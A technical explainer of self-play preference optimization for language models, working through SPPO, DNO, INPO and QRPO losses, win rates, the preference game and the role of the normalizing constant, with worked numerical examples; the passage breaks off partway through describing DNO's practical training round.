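# Estimated win rates against the current policy as training targets in self-play preference optimization

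## Preference models, tilted distributions and the win rate of a response

Self-play preference optimization trains a language model on its own answers. For each prompt, the model generates several answers, and a second model estimates how often each would beat the others. A training step then makes the frequent winners more probable and the frequent losers less probable, and the procedure repeats with the updated model. It is a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers adjust a language model towards answers that people prefer. Most RLHF methods assign each answer a numerical reward and train for higher rewards, whereas self-play methods use a win rate instead of that reward.

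Most of the discussion concerns three methods from 2024 that share a few concepts: SPPO (Wu, Sun and colleagues, *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*), DNO (Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, *Direct Nash Optimization*) and INPO (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*).

### Policies, log-ratios and KL divergence

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of its token probabilities, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. The model's probability distribution over whole responses is called a *policy*, written π(y | x). The formulas omit x because the prompt stays fixed in nearly all of the mathematics. The policy at the start of round t is π_t. The *reference policy* π_ref is the fixed starting model, usually one that already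 follows instructions.

During a round, training changes the probability of a response from π_t(y) to π(y). The *log-ratio*, log π(y) − log π_t(y), measures this change in nats, the units of the natural logarithm. A log-ratio of 0 means no change, 0.69 a doubling and −0.69 a halving. Small shifts add up over a long response. An increase of 0.01 nats on each of 300 tokens totals 3 nats, which makes the response about twenty times as probable.

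The *KL divergence* summarises how far apart two whole distributions are. It averages the log-ratio over responses drawn from the first:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. If a policy moves from an even split between two responses to a 75/25 split, the KL divergence of the new policy from the old one is about 0.13 nats.

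### Two kinds of preference model

A preference model estimates P(y ≻ y'). In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) interpret this as the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers response y to response y'. They require P(y ≻ y') + P(y' ≻ y) = 1, so a response compared with itself gets 1/2.

The older kind is the *Bradley-Terry model*. It gives each response a single score r(y), the reward, and derives every comparison from the difference between two scores:

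P(y ≻ y') = σ(r(y) − r(y')), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a win probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two points gives 88%. Only differences between scores matter, so adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Developers fit the scores to labelled pairs by maximum likelihood. Giving each response a single score strongly restricts the preferences that the model can express. If a beats b at odds of 3 to 1 and b beats c at 2 to 1, then a must beat c at 6 to 1. The model therefore cannot represent a cycle in which a usually beats b, b usually beats c and c usually beats a.

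A *pairwise* model drops the restriction by taking both responses as input together. PairRM, which Wu and colleagues used for SPPO, is a small example with 0.4 billion parameters. The LLM-Blender project built it on an existing text encoder, DeBERTa-v3-large, and trained it on six datasets of human preferences. It outputs a relative score s(y, y'), and σ(s(y, y')) is used as the preference probability. Since s(a, b) + s(b, c) need not equal s(a, c), its preferences can be intransitive, meaning a may beat b, b beat c, and c beat a.

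The original reason for reading two candidates side by side was practical. Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023) argued in *LLM-Blender* that good models often produce answers that differ only slightly, and that a network that scores each answer alone can miss the difference. When a network reads both answers together, the result can depend on which comes first, so they shuffled the order during training to make the results more consistent.

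The pairwise design's advantage in accuracy is less clear than its advantage in flexibility. Zhang and colleagues cite an accuracy of about 70% for Bradley-Terry reward models and a clear advantage for pairwise ones. On the Auto-J test of pairwise comparisons, LLM-Blender reports 59.1% agreement for PairRM, 59.9% for the 13-billion-parameter reward model UltraRM, and 61.9% for GPT-4. PairRM does well for its size on this test, but it does not match human judgement closely.

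### The reward-tilted distribution

With a reward r in hand, standard RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E averages over responses drawn from π. The first term favours high rewards. The second charges for departure from the reference policy, at a rate that the weight β sets. The penalty has a purpose: the reward model is reliable only near the kind of text it learned from, and an unpenalised policy could collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

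This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues set out in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), drawing on earlier work:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The *normalizing constant* Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, and it makes the probabilities add up to one. Written in terms of π*, the objective is β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). Only the KL term depends on π, and it is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* maximizes the objective.

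The result is a *reward-tilted distribution*, which is the reference policy with its probabilities reweighted towards high rewards. Suppose π_ref gives a plain answer with probability 90% and a better one with probability 10%, and their rewards are 0 and 1. At β = 0.5, the better answer's probability rises to about 45%. At β = 0.1, its probability is more than 99.9%. A response that π_ref never produces still has zero probability, however high its reward.

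Z is the obstacle to using the formula directly, because the sum runs over every possible text. *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO) gets round it by solving the formula for the reward, r(y) = β log [π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z, and noting that the unknown β log Z cancels in the difference between two rewards. Putting that difference into the Bradley-Terry model gives a loss that training can minimise directly on labelled pairs, with y_w the preferred response and y_l the rejected one:

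−log σ( β log [π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − β log [π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)] )

As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out, this removes the separate reward model and the reinforcement-learning stage. The loss still relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption.

### Win rates against a policy

A pairwise model supplies no score for a single response, but averaging over opponents produces one. The *win rate* of a response y against a policy π is

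P(y ≻ π) = the average of P(y ≻ y') over responses y' drawn from π

Averaging once more, over responses y drawn from a policy μ, gives the win rate of one policy against another, P(μ ≻ π).

Every policy has a win rate of 1/2 against itself. If y and y' are drawn independently from π, swapping them does not change their joint distribution, so the average of P(y ≻ y') equals the average of P(y' ≻ y). The two averages add up to one, so each is 1/2. This holds for any preference model that meets the sum-to-one condition.

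A response's win rate also changes as the policy changes. Suppose a policy produces a good answer A 20% of the time and a weaker answer B 80% of the time, and A beats B in 90% of comparisons. A's win rate against the policy is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 82%, and B's is 42%. If training then raises A's share to 80%, A's win rate falls to 58% and B's to 18%, although neither answer has changed. A fixed reward would stay the same for each answer. The average win rate, weighted by how often the policy produces each answer, is 50% both before and after training.

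Munos and colleagues proved that the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model, given unlimited labels on pairs sampled from π, assigns every response its correct win rate against π, even though it may be wrong about particular pairs. This result applies to the policy that supplied the pairs. Unless the true preferences follow a Bradley-Terry model exactly, pairs from a different policy can lead to different scores. So a reward model refitted in every round could in principle give the same win rates as a pairwise model, while one fitted only once generally could not. A perfect pairwise model needs no refitting, since P(y ≻ y') does not depend on where the two responses came from, but one trained on limited data is still likely to be worse on unfamiliar text.

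### The preference game

Win rates between policies define a game. Two players each choose a policy. The first receives P(π ≻ π') and the second receives the remainder, 1 − P(π ≻ π'), so the payoffs always add up to one. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by switching alone. In this symmetric game both players can choose the same equilibrium policy:

π* = the policy that maximises, over π, the minimum over π' of P(π ≻ π')

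No other policy beats π* more than half the time. A policy with this property is also called a *von Neumann winner*. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) writes the game as a matrix of preference probabilities that, added to its transpose, gives a matrix of ones. Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that this game has an equilibrium.

The equilibrium matters most where no "best response" exists. Munos and colleagues construct such a case from three people who each rank three responses consistently:

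| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | A | B |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | A | B | C |

Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A single score for each response would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. The best Bradley-Terry fit to evenly sampled pairs gives all three responses the same score and predicts a 50% win rate in every comparison, but the majority's choice actually wins 67% of the time. A policy that always answers A loses two times in three to one that always answers C. The equilibrium policy gives each response a probability of one third, and every response wins half the time against that mixture. Pooling different people's preferences is enough to produce the cycle, so the example does not depend on whether individuals hold cyclic preferences, which has long been disputed.

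INPO works with a version of the game that penalises departure from the reference policy. The first player's payoff becomes

P(π ≻ π') − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ · KL(π' ‖ π_ref)

with τ as the weight of the penalty. Munos and colleagues showed that this game has exactly one equilibrium. A policy's distance from it has a natural measure, which *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines as 1/2 minus the policy's penalised payoff against its most damaging opponent. The guarantee of winning at least half the time now applies to the penalised payoff. As Zhang and colleagues note, it carries over to the plain win rate only when the penalty terms are negligible.

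### How the benchmarks score a model

The 2024 papers report their results mainly on three public tests of open-ended answers. AlpacaEval 2.0 gives a model 805 instructions and reports the average probability that a GPT-4 Turbo judge prefers the model's answers to those of a fixed baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo. Arena-Hard (Li, Chiang and colleagues, *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, 2024) uses 500 difficult prompts. A judge model compares each answer with a fixed baseline's in both orders, and a Bradley-Terry fit converts the judgments into a win rate. MT-Bench has 80 multi-turn questions, and GPT-4 grades each answer on its own.

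All of these judges are language models, with biases that a trained policy can exploit. The best documented is a preference for longer answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) told the baseline model to answer in as much detail as possible, and its AlpacaEval score against its own ordinary answers rose from 50% to 64.3%. Their *length-controlled* (LC) win rate uses a regression to estimate what the score would be if both answers were equally long. With this correction, the detailed answers scored 51.6%.

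### The round that the methods share

SPPO, DNO and INPO all run the same loop:

1. Sample several responses to each prompt from the current policy π_t.
2. Compare the responses with one another, using a preference model or a stronger language model as the judge.
3. Turn the comparisons into numerical targets for the log-ratios, or for differences between them.
4. Fit a new policy π_{t+1} to those targets by gradient descent.
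5. Repeat, with π_{t+1} as the source of the next samples.

Rosset and colleagues call this arrangement *batched on-policy* training. The current policy generates all the samples for a round in one large batch at the start, whereas conventional reinforcement learning draws new samples after each small update. The SPPO experiments ran for three rounds, each with about 20,000 prompts and five responses per prompt.

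The ideal outcome of a round, for SPPO and DNO, is

π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π_t)) / Z

which has the form of the reward-tilted distribution, with π_t in place of π_ref and the win rate in place of the reward. The *step size* η controls how far one round moves the policy. (The DNO and INPO papers use the same letter for its inverse.) In the example with answers A and B, one ideal round at η = 1 takes A from 20% to about 27%, and at η = 10 to about 93%. INPO adds a pull back towards π_ref. Z is as hard to compute here as it was for a fixed reward, and the methods part ways over how to deal with it: SPPO replaces its logarithm with a constant, while DNO and INPO compare two responses so that it cancels.

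## Fitting each log-ratio to a win rate: the SPPO loss and its constant

SPPO fits each response's log-ratio to a target computed from that response's estimated win rate, using the squared difference as the loss. The exact target includes log Z, which Wu and colleagues replace with η/2. This approximation is accurate when η is small, but they trained with η = 1000, where it can be far off. The loss then produces a rather different update from the one that motivates it.

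### The multiplicative-weights update

Suppose the opponent stays fixed at π_t, and the new policy should beat it as often as possible without moving too far from it. One way to write this is to maximise

E[P(y ≻ π_t)] − (1/η) · KL(π ‖ π_t)

This is the standard RLHF objective with the win rate as the reward and 1/η in the role of β, so its solution is the ideal round given earlier:

π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π_t)) / Z

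This rule is the *multiplicative-weights update*, which Wu and colleagues took from Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire's 1999 work on repeated games. A player in such a game keeps a weight for each option, multiplies each weight by exp(η · payoff) after every round, and rescales the weights to add up to one. In SPPO the options are all possible texts and the payoff is the win rate against the current policy.

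Dividing by Z scales every response's probability by the same factor, so the change in the relative probability of two responses depends only on the difference in their win rates. If one response has a win rate 0.1 higher than another, the update multiplies the ratio of its probability to the other's by exp(0.1η). That factor is about 1.1 at η = 1, 2.7 at η = 10, and 10^43 at η = 1000.

Taking logarithms gives an equation for each response separately:

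log π_{t+1}(y) − log π_t(y) = η · P(y ≻ π_t) − log Z

The left side is the log-ratio, which the model can compute for any text. SPPO treats the right side as a regression target and minimises the average squared error over responses drawn from π_t:

E[( log [π(y)/π_t(y)] − η · P(y ≻ π_t) + log Z )²]

The loss is zero at π_{t+1} if the model can represent that policy. In practice, an estimate from a few samples replaces the exact win rate, which introduces error.

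### Replacing log Z with η/2

Z is the average of exp(η · P(y ≻ π_t)) over responses from the current policy. Fresh samples could in principle estimate it, at the price of more calls to the preference model. But at a large η the average depends almost entirely on rare responses with very high win rates, and a small sample will usually miss them. Wu and colleagues use a constant instead, which turns the loss into

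E[( log [π(y)/π_t(y)] − η · (P(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2) )²]

The target is now positive for a response that wins more than half the time and negative for one that wins less often.

The SPPO paper's appendix justifies the constant with an extreme case, then gives another in which it fails. In the first case, one response in any pair always beats the other, and a coin flip decides which. Averaged over many opponents, every response wins half the time, so Z = exp(η/2) and log Z is exactly η/2.

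The opposite case is a strict ranking, in which the better response always wins. If no single response has a large probability, the win rate of a randomly drawn response is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Z is then the integral of exp(ηu) for u from 0 to 1, which gives

log Z = log[(e^η − 1)/η]

For large η this is close to η − log η, and so to η itself. It is 0.54 at η = 1, where the constant is 0.5; 7.7 at η = 10, where the constant is 5; and about 993 at η = 1000, where the constant is 500.

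The size of the error has a simple expression. Average the equation for the log-ratio over responses drawn from π_t. The left side becomes −KL(π_t ‖ π_{t+1}). On the right, the average win rate of π_t against itself is 1/2, so

log Z = η/2 + KL(π_t ‖ π_{t+1})

The constant is therefore never too large. It is too small by exactly the KL divergence of the old policy from the ideal new one, so it is correct only if the two policies are the same. The shortfall is roughly η²/2 times the variance of the win rates for small η, which explains why the constant works so well when η is small.

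### Three responses at two step sizes

Take a policy that gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A beats B 60% of the time and C 80% of the time, and B beats C 70% of the time. A's win rate against the policy is

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.59

and the same calculation gives 0.49 for B and 0.29 for C. The table shows the targets, in nats, with the exact log Z and with the constant.

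| | η = 1 | η = 10 | η = 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| log Z | 0.506 | 5.42 | 589.3 |
| Constant η/2 | 0.5 | 5 | 500 |
| A, exact / constant | +0.084 / +0.09 | +0.48 / +0.9 | +0.7 / +90 |
| B, exact / constant | −0.016 / −0.01 | −0.52 / −0.1 | −99 / −10 |
| C, exact / constant | −0.216 / −0.21 | −2.52 / −2.1 | −299 / −210 |

At η = 1, the exact update moves A from 50% to about 54%, and the constant shifts each target by a negligible 0.006 nats. At η = 1000, the exact update puts essentially all the probability on A, so A's log-ratio is log 2, or about 0.7, but the target with the constant is 90.

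No policy can meet that target. A probability cannot exceed 1, so a response's log-ratio cannot exceed −log π_t(y), which is 0.7 for A. The constant target for A already exceeds this limit at η = 10.

The log-ratio of a longer response can rise further. A 300-token response with an average log-probability of −0.5 per token could in theory gain 150 nats. At η = 1000, a win rate of 0.6 gives a target of 100 nats, and a win rate of 0.8 gives 300, which exceeds that limit. Even the 100-nat target is unreachable for almost all responses, because the ratio π(y)/π_t(y) averages at most 1 over responses drawn from π_t, so at most a fraction e^(−100) of them can gain 100 nats. Training could approach such targets only by memorising the responses in its sample.

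### What training does when the targets are out of reach

The gradient of the loss for one response is

2 · ( log [π(y)/π_t(y)] − η · (P(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2) ) · ∇ log π(y)

The term in brackets is the residual. It equals the part of the target that training has yet to cover, with the sign reversed. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also write the gradient in this form in *S-SPPO*, and describe the residual as the weight that sets how strongly SPPO raises or lowers a response's probability.

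At the start of a round, the log-ratio is 0, so the residual, which weights each response's gradient, equals the whole target. With a small η, the residual shrinks as the policy moves and reaches zero once the log-ratio hits its target. If η is large enough that the target is 100 nats, a movement of 5 nats reduces the residual by only 5%, so the weight on each response probably stays close to η · (P(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2) for the whole round.

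That would make SPPO at η = 1000 behave like a *policy gradient* method. Such methods change the log-probability of each sampled response in proportion to its *advantage*, which is its reward minus a baseline, raising it when the advantage is positive and lowering it when the advantage is negative. Here the advantage would be the win rate minus 1/2. This is an inference from the size of the targets, and recording log-ratios during training would test it.

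The published training settings fit this reading. Wu and colleagues' model card for their Llama-3-8B model lists η = 1000, a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and the optimiser RMSProp. It also lists six planned passes over the data, with training stopped after the first. RMSProp divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its recent size. If η only multiplies the gradient, RMSProp removes most of its effect, so doubling η would change little. The learning rate and the number of steps would then determine how far a round moves the policy, whereas in the theory η determines this.

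The theory doesn't support so large a value either. SPPO's convergence theorem uses a step size proportional to 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds.

### The constant as a baseline

Wu and colleagues draw the connection to policy gradients themselves, by another route. They start from the KL-penalised objective with a general reward r and write its gradient as

E[( r(y) − (1/η) · log [π(y)/π_t(y)] − b ) · ∇ log π(y)]

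where E averages over responses from π, and b is a baseline that may depend on the prompt but not on the response. Up to a factor, this is also the gradient of a squared error, the square of the expression in brackets. With the win rate as r and 1/2 as b, the squared error is the SPPO loss divided by η². Wu and colleagues call SPPO a "semi-online" variant of policy gradient, because it draws its samples only once per round.

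On this reading, (1/η) · log Z is the ideal baseline and 1/2 is a convenient substitute. A poor baseline does little harm in policy gradient methods. When the samples come from the policy being trained, the average of ∇ log π(y) is zero, so adding a constant to every advantage changes the gradient's noise but not its expected value. Wu and colleagues accept that the best constant depends on the preference model, and choose 1/2 as a reasonable value.

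The defence is sound for the first step of a round. After that, the policy has moved away from π_t but the samples still come from π_t, and the average of ∇ log π(y) over them is no longer zero. The effect of the wrong constant is then easy to compute. Expanding the square shows that, apart from terms that do not depend on π,

loss with η/2 = loss with log Z + 2 · (log Z − η/2) · KL(π_t ‖ π)

The error in the constant acts as a penalty for leaving π_t. This may well be useful, because an exact round at η = 1000 would be drastic. Consider three equally likely responses with win rates of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2. The exact update gives the first one practically all the probability, since it leads the second by 100 nats. The loss with the constant has its minimum at about two thirds for the first response, one third for the second and almost nothing for the third. As η grows, the minimum approaches

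π(y) ∝ π_t(y) · max(0, P(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2)

so responses that win more than half the time share the probability in proportion to their margin. This describes a policy that can take any shape and trains to completion on unlimited samples. One pass over 20,000 prompts stops far short of that, but even the endpoint differs from the multiplicative-weights update.

Chen and colleagues later modified SPPO's win rates but kept the constant 1/2. They justify it differently, as the natural target when two responses mean the same thing and neither should win. They also describe the usual practice as training on one winner and one loser per prompt. Because these pairs are selected rather than drawn at random from π_t, the baseline argument holds only loosely for them, even at the first step.

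### How public code scales the loss

There are two ways to write the SPPO loss. The first compares the log-ratio with targets of several hundred nats. The second divides both by η, so it compares (1/η) · log-ratio with a number between −1/2 and 1/2. The same policy minimizes both, but the first loss is η² times the second, a factor of a million at η = 1000.

Zare Chavoshi (2025), in *Source code for easydel.trainers.direct_preference_optimization_trainer._fn*, leaves the log-ratio alone. The code belongs to EasyDeL, an open-source training library, and is a third-party version of the method. For the winner's log-ratio a and the loser's log-ratio b it computes

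(a − 0.5/β)² + (b + 0.5/β)²

with β in the role of 1/η. The log-probabilities are sums over all tokens of a response, with no division by length. At β = 0.001, which matches η = 1000, the targets are ±500 nats and an untrained pair starts with a loss of 500,000. The library's default is β = 0.1, with targets of ±5 nats. A user who keeps the default therefore gets a much milder method than the one Wu and colleagues ran, and one in which the brake can work.

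This version also drops the estimated win rates. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual of a widely used training library, calls this option "sppo_hard" and explains that it assigns the winner a win probability of 1 and the loser 0. A narrow preference therefore produces the same targets as an overwhelming one. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, include the estimated win rate in their statement of the SPPO loss, again with an undivided log-ratio and a factor of 1/β on the target.

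### Fitting each response separately

Subtracting one response's equation from another's would remove log Z and any need for a constant. Wu and colleagues did not do this because the resulting loss, like DPO's, would depend only on the gap between the winner's log-ratio and the loser's. Log-ratios of +2 and −2 would give the same loss as −2 and −6, although in the second case the preferred response has become less probable. In DPO training, researchers have often observed both probabilities falling, the loser's faster, with the lost probability going to texts outside the data. SPPO gives the winner its own positive target, so the loss favours raising that response's probability.

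How strong is this effect? With hard labels the two targets are +c and −c, where c = η/2, and the loss splits into two parts:

(a − c)² + (b + c)² = ½ (a − b − 2c)² + ½ (a + b)²

The first part is a loss on the gap alone, of the kind SPPO is supposed to improve on. Only the second part counteracts a fall in both log-ratios. Suppose the winner's and the loser's log-ratios have both fallen by 10 nats. At η = 1000, the first part pushes the gap wider with a force of 1000, and the second pushes the sum back up with a force of 20. At η = 10, the forces are 10 and 20. The second part therefore gives real protection at moderate step sizes, but at the published η = 1000 that protection is weak until the log-ratios become very large in magnitude.

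Estimated win rates can change this. If the winner's win rate is 0.8 and the loser's is 0.4, the targets at η = 1000 are +300 and −100, and the loss pushes the sum of the two log-ratios towards +200. If the two win rates add up to less than one, the loss pushes the sum down. The targets average zero across all responses from the policy, so the loss does not push the log-ratios up in general.

The exact update does not always raise a winner's probability, either. Under a strict ranking and η = 1000, a response that beats 90% of its rivals has an exact target of −93 nats, because nearly all the probability should go to the few responses above it. With the constant, its target is +400. Wu and colleagues defend giving a positive target to every response with a win rate above one half, but at large η this feature comes from the approximation. It may still be the better training signal, but the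 multiplicative-weights update does not justify it.

### Quantile rewards, for which Z is known

*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) keeps the separate target for each response and uses the exact value of log Z. Its method, QRPO, starts from an ordinary reward model, but the mathematics is the same as in SPPO's strict-ranking case.

They first observe that Z depends only on how rewards are distributed under the reference policy, not on which texts receive them. If the distribution has a known form, Z can be calculated. Reward models do not produce a convenient form by themselves, and estimating Z from samples is hopeless when high rewards are rare. For normally distributed rewards with unit variance and β = 0.1, they calculate that a usable estimate would take about 10^40 samples.

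So they replace the reward with its quantile:

R_q(y) = the probability that a response from π_ref has a reward no higher than that of y

A response better than 90% of the reference policy's responses gets 0.9, whatever the raw scores are. If ties are negligible, the quantile of a random response from π_ref is uniform between 0 and 1 for every prompt and every reward model. That gives

Z = β · (exp(1/β) − 1)

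which is SPPO's strict-ranking formula with β = 1/η. The quantile is in fact a win rate, against the reference policy, under the rule that the higher reward always wins. The QRPO loss is

E[( R_q(y) − β log Z − β log [π(y)/π_ref(y)] )²]

For β of 0.1 or less, Matrenok and colleagues drop the −1 in Z as negligible, so β log Z becomes 1 + β log β.

This number is the win rate above which training raises a response's probability. It is 0.77 at β = 0.1, 0.95 at β = 0.01 and 0.99 at β = 0.001, while SPPO's threshold is 0.5 at every β. The table compares the two sets of targets, in nats, under a strict ranking.

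| Share of rivals beaten | η = 10: exact | η = 10: constant | η = 1000: exact | η = 1000: constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −2.7 | 0 | −493 | 0 |
| 90% | +1.3 | +4 | −93 | +400 |
| 100% | +2.3 | +5 | +6.9 | +500 |

With the exact Z, the best response's target is log η, so positive targets stay modest even at an extreme step size. But the other rows show that at η = 1000, nearly every response the model produces should become less probable.

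Best-of-N sampling gives a sense of how aggressive η = 1000 is. Matrenok and colleagues show that QRPO's optimal policy approximates drawing N = 1/β + 1 responses from the reference policy and keeping the best one, which is the best of 11 at β = 0.1. Under a strict ranking, an exact SPPO round at η = 1000 would amount to choosing the best of about 1000. Five responses per prompt give little information about what such a policy would produce.

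At β = 0.1, the log-ratios behave as the theory predicts. In one run on a preference dataset, the preferred responses had an average quantile of 0.91 and the rejected ones 0.45, which implies average targets of about +1.4 and −3.2 nats. The log-ratios of the preferred responses first dipped and then rose above zero, while those of the rejected responses fell. Matrenok and colleagues attribute the dip to the larger gradients from rejected responses, which at first also lower the probability of similar texts.

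QRPO still has to estimate the quantile, so the noise is now in the reward instead of in Z. According to the QRPO paper's analysis, the quantile estimate is much less noisy at commonly used values of β. The best QRPO chat models used one reference response per prompt to estimate the quantile on one dataset and three on the other. One response gives a crude estimate, since the estimated quantile can then only be 0 or 1. It was enough when the training responses came from a stronger model and most of them scored higher than anything the reference policy wrote. When the reference policy generated the training responses, as in SPPO, more reference samples kept improving the result.

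Matrenok and colleagues compared QRPO with DPO, SimPO (a variant of DPO that corrects for length) and REBEL (which fits differences in log-ratios to differences in reward), giving each method the same tuning budget of 225 trained models. QRPO had the highest length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.0 score on both datasets for Llama 8B and was roughly level with the best alternative for Mistral 7B. On LeetCode programming problems, where the reward is the share of tests passed, QRPO scored 32.7% and DPO 30.2%. The results support regression on single responses with a known Z, but they don't measure how much SPPO loses by using its constant, because SPPO was not in the comparison.

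Other methods handle Z differently. DRO, which Matrenok and colleagues mention, learns it with a second network alongside the policy. A*-PO, a 2025 method for reasoning tasks, estimates it before training from the reference policy's samples. It assumes rewards of 0 or 1, so Z depends only on the share of correct answers and is much easier to estimate. The settings that Hugging Face lists use eight samples per prompt, with a β of 0.5 for estimating Z and 0.001 for the regression. The larger β avoids the extreme exponentials in the estimate.

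If SPPO used quantiles as QRPO does, ranking responses by their win rate against π_t and taking the rank as the reward, Z would be known, but the ranking would discard the size of the differences, on which the game-theoretic argument depends. Close to an equilibrium, the policy's responses have win rates near 1/2, so the multiplicative-weights update changes their relative probabilities very little. Ranks would spread win rates as close as 0.499 and 0.501 across the whole range from 0 to 1, and the policy would keep moving. QRPO avoids this problem because it aims at the optimum for a fixed reward, but its quantiles lose information once the policy has moved well beyond the reference. Matrenok and colleagues suggest refreshing the reference policy between rounds, which would bring QRPO's training loop close to SPPO's.

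## Fitting differences between two responses: DNO and INPO

SPPO needs a constant because its loss looks at each response alone. Subtracting the update equation for one response from the equation for another removes log Z exactly, at any step size:

log [π_{t+1}(y)/π_t(y)] − log [π_{t+1}(y')/π_t(y')] = η · (P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y' ≻ π_t))

The left side is the *gap* between the two log-ratios. In the example with responses A, B and C, the win rates of A and C are 0.59 and 0.29, so the gap between their log-ratios should be 0.3η, which is 3 nats at η = 10 and 300 nats at η = 1000.

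DNO and INPO both start from this equation but treat the win rates on its right side differently. DNO's loss contains them, but Rosset and colleagues replaced them with hard labels in the version they trained. For INPO, there is a proof that hard labels suffice if the pairs are sampled in a certain way, but its experiments use a different sampling method.

### What the subtraction changes

The equations for all pairs together determine the new policy, because they fix the ratio of every two probabilities and the probabilities must add up to one. But a training set has only a few pairs per prompt, and a single pair fixes only the difference between its two log-ratios. Both log-ratios can therefore fall together, and this weakness led Wu and colleagues to fit each response separately.

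The simplest loss on pairs is the squared difference between the two sides of the equation, averaged over independent draws y and y' from π_t. It has a close relation to the SPPO loss. Let f(y) be a response's log-ratio minus η times its win rate. The pair loss averages (f(y) − f(y'))², which gives twice the variance of f. The SPPO loss averages (f(y) + η/2)², which gives the variance of f plus the square of the average of f(y) + η/2. That average is −KL(π_t ‖ π), because the average win rate is 1/2. Therefore

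SPPO loss = ½ · pair loss + KL(π_t ‖ π)²

The squared KL term comes from SPPO's constant and penalises leaving π_t. Without this term, the minimiser is the exact multiplicative-weights update, even at η = 1000.

*REBEL* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024) uses this squared loss with an ordinary reward, fitting the gap to η · (r(y) − r(y')). The rival's reward replaces SPPO's fixed 1/2 as the baseline. The paper also describes an extension to intransitive preferences.

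### The DNO loss

Rosset and colleagues pass both sides of the equation through the sigmoid function σ and compare the results by cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicting probabilities. For a pair y₁, y₂:

- target: z = σ(P(y₁ ≻ π_t) − P(y₂ ≻ π_t))
- prediction: q = σ(gap / η)
- loss: −z log q − (1 − z) log(1 − q)

Cross-entropy is smallest when q equals z, which happens when the gap is η times the difference in win rates. The exact update therefore minimises this loss too.

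Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so their difference lies between −1 and 1, and the target, which is the sigmoid of that difference, lies between 0.27 and 0.73. For A against C, the target is σ(0.3) = 0.574, while the probability that A beats C is 80%. The sigmoid only converts the difference into a number that can be used in cross-entropy, and the loss does not assume a Bradley-Terry model.

The gradient for a pair is proportional to z − q, which acts as the pair's weight. At the start of a round the gap is zero and q is 0.5, so the pair A, C starts with a weight of 0.074. The largest possible starting weight is 0.23, for a response that always wins paired with one that always loses. The weight shrinks as the gap grows and reaches zero when q equals z.

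With exact win rates, the two responses in a pair can come from any source. The equation holds for every pair, so the choice of pairs affects how accurately the policy learns the update, but not the update itself. Only the opponents used to compute the win rates have to come from π_t. Rosset and colleagues use this freedom to include responses from a stronger model.

### How close a finite sample comes

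Theorem 1 of the DNO paper bounds the distance between the learned policy and the exact update after a single round of training on N pairs:

average squared distance ≤ constant · C_t · R² · log(|Π|/δ) / N

The distance is *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of responses. |Π| is the number of policies that the model can represent, which the theorem assumes is finite, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. R is the largest absolute log-ratio that a round allows. The theorem also assumes that the model can represent the exact update.

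The *coverage coefficient* C_t is the average squared error in the gap on pairs with one response from the exact update and one from the learned policy, divided by the same average on pairs like those in the training set. If the training pairs resemble pairs drawn from those two policies, the ratio is moderate. If the exact update gives high probability to responses that are rare in the training set, the learned policy can fit its data well and still be far from the exact update, and the ratio can be very large.

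Good training pairs therefore come from policies close to the exact update. One could sample from the update itself by rejection sampling, generating many responses with π_t and discarding most of those with low win rates. Rosset and colleagues argue that the loss from discarding responses would be about as large as the loss from the poorer coverage of plain samples, so sampling directly from π_t is comparable. They expect C_t to stay moderate in practice because fine-tuning changes a language model's behaviour only a little.

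That expectation fits small steps better than large ones, because R must be at least as large as the log-ratios of the exact update. In the example with A, B and C, R must be at least 2.5 nats at η = 10 and 299 nats at η = 1000, which multiplies the factor R² by more than ten thousand. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), who independently re-implemented DNO in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, add that a neural network is not guaranteed to meet the theorem's conditions, and that the bound is informative only when the coefficient is small.

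### DNO-Prct, the version that was trained

The exact loss needs the win rate of every response against π_t, and a good estimate of one takes many comparisons. Rosset and colleagues therefore trained a practical variant, DNO-Prct. They call the trained model the student and GPT-4-Turbo the teacher. A round runs as follows:

1. The student generates five responses to each prompt, at temperature 0.7, and the teacher's own answer joins them as a sixth candidate.
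2. The teacher reads all six side by side and scores each on a 6-point scale, for qualities such as correctness, expert knowledge and conciseness.
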